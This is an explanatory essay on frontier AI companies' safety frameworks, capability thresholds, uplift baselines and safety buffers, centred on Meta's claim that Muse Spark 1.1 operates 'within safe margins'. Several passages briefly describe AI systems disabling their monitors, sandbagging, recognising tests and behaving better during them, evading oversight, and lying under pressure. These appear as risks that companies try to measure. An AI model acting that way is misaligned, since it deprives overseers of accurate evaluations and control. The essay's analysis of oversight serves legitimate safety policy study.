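# Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and their claims of safe margins

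## Safety frameworks and the claim that a model is within safe margins

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test a model for severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon, and what they do when the results reach a limit. When they release a model, they also report where it stands against those limits. On 9 July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, a model that writes code, operates computers and powers the Meta AI assistant. In its launch post that day, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), Meta wrote that its evaluations show the model "operates within safe margins" for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity risks, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

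Most readers will understand Meta's claim of safe margins as they would a similar claim about a lift. An engineer knows roughly what weight would snap the cable, the posted limit is much lower, and the margin is the difference between the two. These readers will take Meta to mean that it knows how capable a model has to be before people get hurt, and that it measured this model and found it well below that point.

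Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that, without safeguards, the company could not rule out that the model reaches its "high risk" level in both the chemical and biological domain and the cyber domain. (To rule out a dangerous capability is to show, with stated confidence, that the model lacks it.) Meta released the model because it judged that its safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". The claim that the model is within safe margins therefore depends on safeguards for these two risks, and rests on the model itself only for the third, loss of control.

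### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from ARC Evals, then the testing arm of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and now called METR. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) proposed that a developer should state in advance what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy, in METR's view, would name the test results that would require the company to stop, describe the protections it relies on, and explain how it will catch warning signs early. The company would also have to be ready to pause, and to let outsiders check whether it keeps its commitments.

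METR hoped that these policies would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it's too early to worry. Development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and continue otherwise. METR noted that this works only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". It also said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation. It allowed that, in some scenarios, a company that saw its rivals racing ahead dangerously and had exhausted its other options might continue too, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

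Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 into effect on 19 September, a week before METR's post, and credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the underlying framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. Level 3 was for a model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses about the same threshold for "severe harm". In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release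 whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures.

In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft. The comparison is a bit generous, because carmakers already know the failures they are testing for, such as crashes. Anthropic notes in the policy that the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, while the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built yet.

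OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the framework required the company to score each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, so a model could be very capable of harm and still qualify for release. Meta's procedure now has the same structure.

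*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's safety framework on 17 May 2024. The framework is based on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. A copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, also includes the company's plan for "early warning evaluations", tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

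Four days later, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed commitments that the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. According to the UK government's press release, they also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

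Not all the companies that promised a safety policy have published one. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a published policy had more than doubled that year.

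The twelve documents differ in what they include. All describe protections for released models, but only nine, by METR's count, contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or stop release or development. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's abilities.

### One model, from threat scenario to release

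Muse Spark 1.1 is an example of how this works in practice. The rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* introduced the framework as a more rigorous replacement for the company's first one, with a new section on loss of control.

The process begins with threat modelling. Meta picks catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works out with experts how an AI model could help cause them. One such outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people without much skill. This could happen if, for example, a small group of them learned enough science to succeed at complex laboratory work. Meta then identifies the abilities a model would need to help them, such as graduate-level chemistry or explaining technical papers to a non-expert, and the tests measure those abilities.

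The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available tools. Suppose two groups of students attempt the same laboratory task, one with textbooks and a search engine, the other with those and the model. If 20% of the first group and 50% of the second succeed, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The result can depend heavily on which other tools are included in the comparison. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models, because otherwise every company could use its rivals' dangerous models to justify its own.

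Uplift studies with real people are slow, so Meta first runs quicker tests to decide whether more testing is needed. In cybersecurity, for example, it gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the success rate stays under 75% in every category, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" and tests no further. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and must run harder, more realistic tests before settling the level.

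A low score is informative only if the testers tried hard to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking puzzle in a single chat reply may well solve it when testers let it run commands, read the error messages and try again. Meta commits to giving its models suitable tools and a generous limit on how much text they can work through, and to reading the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix.

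Testers also have to remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. If a model declines to answer a question about nerve agents, testers don't learn whether it knows the answer. A model tested without the safeguards that protect it in deployment is called "unmitigated", but companies differ on which safeguards they remove. In Meta's evaluation report, the "unmitigated" version of Muse Spark 1.1 lacks the surrounding filters but has still been trained to refuse harmful requests. A separate variant called "Helpful" has not had that training, and Meta uses it as an upper bound where refusals might hide an ability. Meta calls the version that customers get, with all the filters on, "System".

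The risk of losing control of a model depends on both its abilities and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a coding assistant may be able to switch off the program that monitors it. The only way to find out whether it tends to do so when the monitor slows its work is to put it in that situation many times and count how often it switches the monitor off.

After receiving the results, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level of "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". Muse Spark 1.1 kept its predecessor's "high" rating for chemical and biological risk. Meta could not rule out "high" for cybersecurity, and it rated loss of control "moderate or lower". Under the framework, Meta may release a "high" model only after putting safeguards in place and checking that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

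Other developers besides Meta have released models with added protections when they could not rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all doing so in 2025, after tests could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons.

The safeguards for Muse Spark 1.1 include training to refuse harmful requests, filters around the model, and monitoring for patterns in a user's requests over time. Meta withholds the full list because it says disclosure would weaken the safeguards. The usual measure of such protections is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks in a test that obtain what the safeguards should prevent. Meta reports a rate of 2.8% for Muse Spark 1.1 on one of its own tests of cyber misuse in chat, or 28 successes for every 1,000 attempts.

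Meta's reviewers then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. No formula converts an attack success rate into a risk level. The reviewers usually return to the threat scenarios and reassess how much the model would contribute to them, given the safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the previous model, refers to "acceptable levels of residual risks". That phrase is more accurate than "safe margins" because this procedure can only produce a decision by people at the company that the remaining risk is tolerable.

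The Chief AI Officer or the Director can then ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 first to a small set of outside users and then, on 9 July, to everyone else, including developers who build their own products on it. Meta centred its assessment on the developers' version because it gives users the most freedom. It published the evaluation report with the release. Most companies call this kind of document a system card. Meta calls it a "preparedness report" in its framework, but the reports for its last two models have different titles on their covers.

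### The claim as an argument

Meta's claim that Muse Spark 1.1 is "within safe margins" is the conclusion of an argument, although Meta doesn't lay it out as one. The test results support that conclusion only if six assumptions are true. If any of them is false, Meta hasn't shown that the model is safe, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

1. The threshold lies below serious harm. Meta drew its "high" line at a model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Staying under that line is only reassuring if a model that contributes somewhat less than substantially can't already get a lot of people killed.

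2. The distance to the threshold covers error and growth. Test scores are noisy. Models also get more capable after release, as users find better prompts and attach new tools. Anthropic's 2023 policy made some allowance for this: a model counted as level 3 if extra work costing under 1% of its total training cost would get it there.

3. The tests find what the model can do. A bad score might mean that the model lacks the ability. It might also mean that the testers gave it poor tools, asked the wrong questions, or faced a model that held back.

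4. Where the model reaches the threshold, the safeguards hold. They have to hold against people who want to get through and can try as often as they like, and not just against the attacks in the test set. Meta's claim about chemical, biological and cyber risks leans heavily on this premise.

5. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. A model may recognise a test for what it is, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better for as long as the test lasts. Meta takes the possibility seriously enough to list it in its framework, as one of the ways in which people could lose control of an AI system.

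6. Outsiders can rely on the judge. Meta wrote the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and announced that its own model had passed. This is self-certification, and it asks the public to trust both the competence of Meta's staff and their willingness to deliver bad news to a company with a launch date.

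## Capability thresholds and how companies define them

Whether a company's threshold lies below serious harm depends on what it measures. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a biology graduate through producing a known pathogen. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of the harm. A company could, for example, refuse to release any model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing a thousand people by more than one in 100,000.

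The risk a capability adds depends on how many groups try to misuse it, how much it raises their chance of success, and how many of them safeguards stop. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. A new model raises that chance to 1 in 100. If every group uses it, the model adds 20 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.18 successful attacks a year, or one every five or six years. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting any help, the model adds 0.018 a year, or about one every 55 years.

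Nobody knows the real values of most of these numbers. Testers can roughly estimate how much a model improves a group's chances, but they can't learn from testing it whether 2, 20 or 200 groups are trying. The estimated harm is directly proportional to that number.

Companies mostly set capability thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of DeepMind's policy, the company considers the likelihood of harm later, when it judges whether safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

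Companies' names for their thresholds don't reliably indicate which kind they are. Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds", but it assigns them mainly by testing what a model can do before safeguards. Google calls its levels capability levels, but it defines the one for cyber attacks as enough help to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, so applying that definition literally would require knowing how many attackers there are.

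### The current definitions

Companies revise these definitions often. Meta's and Google's date from April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, after a complete rewrite in February and three smaller revisions. OpenAI's definitions are the oldest, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain its compliance with new laws, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

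The table summarises the definitions. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the makers of the software don't yet know about.

| Company | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Loss of control and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | High: could substantially contribute to known medium-impact weapons reaching less skilled people, high-impact weapons reaching skilled groups, or novel biological weapons | High: could substantially contribute to cheaper large-scale attacks, automated zero-day attacks or mass fraud | High: could substantially contribute to people losing the ability to evaluate AI before deployment or to monitor it in use |
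| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a threat without human help | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | High: works like a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |
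| Anthropic | Non-novel: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic weapons. Novel: substitutes for scarce top specialists | None | AI with enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier; AI that replaces Anthropic's researchers or doubles the pace of progress |
| Google | Tracked: material risk of attacks causing significant harm. Critical: additional expected harm at severe scale | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Tracked: stealthy enough that Google can't rule out serious damage to human control. Critical: AI progress speeds up substantially, or AI fully automates a research team's work |

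A model could cross one company's chemical and biological threshold and stay under another's, even though the definitions look similar. For example, a model that can help a biology graduate grow a known pathogen, but not spread it, would cross OpenAI's High threshold, which only requires that novices can create the threat. It would arguably fall short of Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, which covers people who both make and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Meta might rate the model "high" even if no pathogen were involved, since one of its scenarios is about small groups learning to succeed at complex laboratory work.

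Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. It describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, trying to make something at least as bad as COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design through to release. Anthropic calls the non-novel and novel thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, but doesn't use those labels in its current policy.

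The companies disagree on whether cyber capabilities need a threshold. Anthropic's table has none for them, so a model could become excellent at hacking without crossing any threshold in it, unless those skills also let the model sabotage its developer. Meta covers cyber attacks and large-scale scams, including "pig butchering", in which a fraudster spends weeks building a relationship with the victim. Google has no separate level for scams, but it has an exploratory one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

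When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cyber and the company uses it widely in-house, OpenAI requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour. A model that can break into well-defended systems might also break out of the closed environment in which OpenAI tests it, or disable the software that monitors it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that no other category triggers these protections, and expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set the cyber threshold. If it is too high, a model could be capable of undermining its monitors well before OpenAI has to guard against that.

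A company can also change the wording of a threshold when applying it. OpenAI's Critical definition refers to working exploits "of all severity levels" in hardened critical systems, with no human intervention. *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post in which OpenAI first placed a model at this level, explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The post's wording is easier to understand and somewhat easier to satisfy.

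The companies measure quite different things for loss of control. Meta looks at whether people can still test and monitor a model. Its first check is whether the model can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, along with simple tests of whether it can adapt its behaviour to an evaluation or pursue a side task while doing its main one. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on use as well as ability, so giving a model more access could be enough to push it over the threshold. OpenAI has no threshold for long periods of autonomous action, self-replication or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests). It studies these as "Research Categories" until it can measure them better.

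A model reaches Google's tracked level for stealth when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight mean that the company "cannot rule out" serious damage to human control. The model can therefore reach this level without proof that it could cause such damage, whereas most of the other definitions require someone to show that the model has the dangerous ability.

### Speeding up AI research

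Thresholds for AI research apply when a model helps build its successors so fast that safety work can't keep up. Anthropic has revised its definition twice in 2026, in versions 3.1 and 3.4 of its framework, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, research automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks set to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress brings three times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, and because yearly gains multiply, the result would be a gain of about 81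 times (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 also settled how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools bring it back to normal, the tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue as before. That's defensible if the aim is to catch runaway acceleration. But AI could come to account for half of a company's progress without crossing the threshold, as long as the total rate stayed flat and people still did some of the work.

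Some of these definitions are also met too late to serve as warnings. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. A company that waited for this evidence would already be several months into the acceleration it was meant to prepare for. OpenAI partly addresses this with an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, and Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

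### How much help is substantial

Most of these definitions depend on a vague word. OpenAI uses "meaningful", Anthropic uses "significantly", and Meta's standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta defines that phrase in its glossary as being "a material factor" in the outcome, which is also vague.

A test that scores the average quality of a model's answers could rate help that slightly speeds up work on a weapon about the same as help that makes the weapon possible. For example, a chemist who would take a year to make a weapon might finish two weeks sooner because a model summarises papers for her. Most people wouldn't call that substantial help. Another chemist might be stuck on a single step and would give up if the model didn't tell him what he was doing wrong. The model may write far less for him, but he wouldn't make the weapon without it.

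Meta defines its cyber threshold better, with examples of what would meet it. A model is "high" if, in ten tries, it can complete at least one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms. A model that produces working code to exploit a critical flaw in popular software would also qualify. An outsider could use the results of such a test to check whether Meta applied its own rule.

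Thresholds for chemical and biological risks are less definite. Meta compares models with domain experts where it can, and looks for performance good enough to remove an existing bottleneck, but it names no score at which a model becomes "high". This is partly unavoidable, because testers can't ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen the way they can let a model attack a fake company network. They have to use harmless stand-ins and argue about how well those represent the real thing.

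Vague definitions matter less when a framework has several levels, because readers can at least see a model move up the scale. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, but in 2025 the company dropped Low and Medium, saying they played no role in its procedures. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts this but argues that the levels helped people think about how dangerous a given model was. Meta's framework also makes no distinctions below "high", since its "moderate or lower" level covers everything from a harmless chatbot to a model just short of that threshold.

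Meta tightened its standard in one respect. The main test in its 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning it would be the essential controlling factor. Hardly any model could meet that test if a rival's model offered the same help. Under the newer "substantially contribute" standard, a model can count as dangerous even if other models offer the same help.

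### Help compared with what?

Rival models have made it hard to choose a baseline for measuring uplift. In the earlier example, 20% of students succeeded at a laboratory task without the model and 50% succeeded with it, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If 45% succeed with the best rival model, the new model's uplift over that rival is only 5 points, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

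If the baseline always includes the latest rival models, the danger can grow without any study detecting it. Suppose ten models come out in succession, and each raises the share of students who complete the task by 5 points. The share climbs from 20% to 70%, but no single study finds an uplift of more than 5 points.

Most developers define their thresholds against a fixed baseline. For biological and chemical help, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and for AI research help it is what the company's researchers could do in 2024. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. In 2023, Anthropic excluded rival language models from its baseline. It now measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

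Meta's framework uses two inconsistent baselines. It includes only outcomes that people can't currently achieve without general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios involve attacks that are much cheaper or faster than they would be without frontier AI. But its glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including "existing AI models". A model could therefore make a weapon much easier to build than it was before AI and still show almost no uplift in the study meant to detect this.

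Even the companies with fixed baselines take rivals' models into account later, when they decide which safeguards they need. Google considers whether another company's public model has reached the same level with weaker protections, because Google's own release would then be less likely to add much risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

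There's a sensible argument for judging a model by how much risk it adds to what other models already pose. If anyone can download an unguarded model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a company doesn't prevent much by making its own model refuse. But every company can make this argument, and together they may create a large risk to which each contributes only a little. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what rivals already offer. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report when the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

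A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. By 2026 it's difficult to run a control group that works as people did in 2021, since the volunteers have used chatbots for years and search engines now answer questions with AI. And as models improve, nearly all of them will cross a threshold based on 2021, so it will no longer distinguish between them. A fixed baseline is still the better choice for a threshold, because a company can't change the result by waiting for its rivals to catch up. The comparison with rivals belongs in the decision about release, and readers need to see both figures to know which one the company relied on.

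### A risk that "cannot be mitigated"

Part of Meta's definition of its critical level conflicts with its statement that its levels represent a model's risk before any safeguards. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, which testers can assess before adding safeguards. But a model is also critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". To find out whether the risk can be mitigated, Meta would have to design safeguards and see whether they work.

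Meta may deploy a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model that is critical because nothing can reduce its risk can never meet that condition, and if Meta does find safeguards that work, the model was never critical on those grounds.

The phrase "in the proposed deployment context" suggests a more charitable reading, in which the label describes a model together with its release plan. If Meta published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone could run it on their own computer and strip out any safeguards, so the risk would be impossible to mitigate. If Meta offered the same model only through its own servers, with filters in place, it might no longer be critical. It is reasonable to assess a model and its release plan together, but Meta shouldn't describe the result as a measurement of the model before safeguards.

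Elsewhere in the framework, Meta explains part of the critical level for chemical and biological risks more clearly. Its concern is that a model could contribute to a threat scenario even before full deployment, for instance if someone stole its weights or Meta's own staff used it. Testers could assess this without knowing whether any particular filter works.

OpenAI avoids the circularity by leaving safeguards out of its definition. A model is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, whether or not OpenAI can contain that threat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviewing a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether the protections are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

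### What xAI's numbers measure

Elon Musk's company xAI instead set numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) requires a deployed system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests for help with things like biological or chemical weapons). The system must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

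These limits are clear, and anyone with the test questions can check whether a model meets them. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small model with almost no knowledge of chemistry fails if it answers 10% of the restricted queries with nonsense, while a model with expert knowledge of nerve agents passes if it answers 4% of them, although its answers could get people killed.

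The refusal rate measures safeguards. It would make sense as a limit on residual risk for a model that xAI already assumes to be dangerous, but even then, answering 1 in 20 requests is a loose limit for a determined user. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who rewords a request 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. The model might answer the same few questions every time and never answer the rest, in which case the risk depends on which questions it answers, and the average doesn't show that.

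Meta has similar numbers, although it uses them alongside capability levels. Its example criteria for BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support biological weapons development, are at least 80% safe responses to ordinary requests and at least 40% when users try typical tricks to get past the safeguards. A system could meet both criteria while responding unsafely to 20% of ordinary requests and 60% of those using tricks. Meta calls these minimums illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models.

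The MASK limit concerns how a model tends to behave, so it's at least relevant to loss of control. xAI would accept a model that lies in 49% of the test's high-pressure situations. Meta's example threshold is a score of at least 40%, which appears to allow dishonesty in up to 60% of cases. Neither company explains why people could control a model that lies about half the time under pressure but not one that lies slightly more often. The thresholds seem to reflect what current models can achieve more than what would keep a model under control.

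### Putting a number on the risk

Some thresholds set precise limits on things other than danger, while others describe danger without saying exactly where the limit is. Critics want companies to state a probability and scale of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a scale but no probability. OpenAI will release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't say how small the risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that OpenAI hasn't committed to much, because it doesn't commit to a particular level of assurance.

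Meta doesn't give a clear scale either. Its cyber outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and one of its examples is the theft of a single company's most important trade secrets. The loss from such a theft could be thousands of times smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI has in mind. So two companies could both say their models are below the threshold for catastrophic cyber risk and mean very different things.

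Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined how AI developers could do something similar. A company might, for example, limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. They found such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when making decisions.

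The developers reply that nobody can estimate these numbers well enough yet. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Meta calls quantifying risk an imperfect science and notes that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop. Anthropic says it can't specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and accepts that another company may have very different standards for a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

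The developers are right that a numerical estimate of risk would be mostly guesswork. Aviation risk estimates draw on decades of flight records, while the calculation at the start of this section used an invented count of 20 groups. If a company had to prove that its model added less than a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, its staff would probably adjust their guesses until the result fell below that limit.

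Unreliable risk estimates are no reason for companies to avoid saying how much risk is acceptable. When Meta decides that "high" begins at a certain level of help, it has already judged how many deaths are likely on either side of the line. Writing that judgement down, even as a wide range, would let outsiders dispute it. Koessler and her co-authors don't ask companies to estimate the risk precisely for every release, so the complaint about unreliable estimates doesn't really answer their proposal.

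OpenAI has since suggested a threshold even further removed from harm. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass people in intelligence, in a post quoted in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with proof that they could monitor their models well enough.

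According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing evenly among ten options. Perplexity would give regulators a single scale for all models, so they would not have to decide what counts as "substantial" help with a weapon.

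Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to what people can do with the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could become much more dangerous while its score stayed the same. He also accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI has published its models' scores to help develop a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

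## What a margin below a threshold could mean

Engineers express a margin as a safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load they expect it to carry. If a lift cable snaps at 10 tonnes and the full lift weighs one tonne, the safety factor is 10. The spare strength covers what the engineer can't know exactly, such as flaws in the steel, wear, and overloading.

For an AI model, the expected load would correspond to the model's capability, and the breaking load would correspond to the capability threshold. The safety factor would then be the threshold divided by the model's measured capability.

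The threshold and the model's measured ability are both much less certain than the equivalent numbers for a lift. Manufacturers learn how strong a cable is by pulling samples until they break. AI developers can't test a threshold that way, by releasing better and better models until one causes an attack, so they have to make an informed guess. The model's ability is uncertain too, because testers may miss some of it and users keep finding ways to get more out of the model after release.

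An engineer can divide one load by the other because both are in tonnes. A developer likewise needs a single scale that measures both the model and the threshold, but there is no agreed scale for help with biological weapons, for instance. Developers and regulators have instead used "margin" and "buffer" for several other things, some of which aren't distances in ability.

### Buffers in compute and time

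Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came close to a real safety factor. It called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model and the next threshold. Effective compute counts both computing power and improvements in method, so a better training method that gives the same results as four times the computing power raises effective compute fourfold.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year of progress, effective compute grows ninefold, so a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or five if progress were twice as fast. The buffer has to last until the next round of tests. Later versions of the policy required full tests once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last round, and a sixfold buffer would exceed that growth by a factor of 1.5.

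A compute buffer measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Six times the effective compute might make a model slightly better at explaining why an experiment failed, or it might make a useless model useful. Nobody can tell whether a sixfold buffer is ample or dangerously small without knowing how ability in that field grows with compute.

Anthropic dropped the number in version 2.0, in October 2024. It explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently what buffer it needed. It also raised the limit on improvements that could build up between full tests from three months' worth to six. It said that testing every three months had pushed staff to run frequent tests when they could have been making the tests more thorough.

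Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Under version 2.1, from March 2025, this meant showing that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in the techniques that a moderately resourced group could use on it. The company included headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model, or a thief stole and improved it, in the months after testing. It admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

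Two other rules in that version partly served as a buffer. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. And if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed it. Anthropic kept the same testing schedule in version 2.2, which was in effect until February 2026.

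Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its public models and some internal ones. For each threat, the report estimates the residual risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic still discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds, but version 3.0 doesn't require any particular distance below them.

### Alarms below the threshold

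A company can also set a lower level as a warning. Google does this with "alert thresholds", which it sets "marginally earlier" than its Critical Capability Levels. They are meant to signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google then works out how close the model is to that level and prepares a response, which usually means adding protections.

Google calls the gap between the alarm and the critical level its safety buffer. It may test more often, or move the alarm, if progress speeds up enough to make the buffer inadequate. This approach is right, because a buffer only has to last until the next test. But Google doesn't say how large the buffer is or commit to a fixed interval between tests. It runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and repeats it for later versions only if they have improved enough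 to undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

Google can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Sometimes this will be correct, because the threshold may have been too sensitive. But outsiders can't tell whether Google is correcting a bad threshold or ignoring a valid warning unless it publishes the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level before and after the change.

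Google's "tracked" levels mark smaller harms of their own, rather than serving as early warnings. Google defines alert thresholds only for its critical levels, so a model can reach a tracked level, such as the one for stealth, without first triggering an alert.

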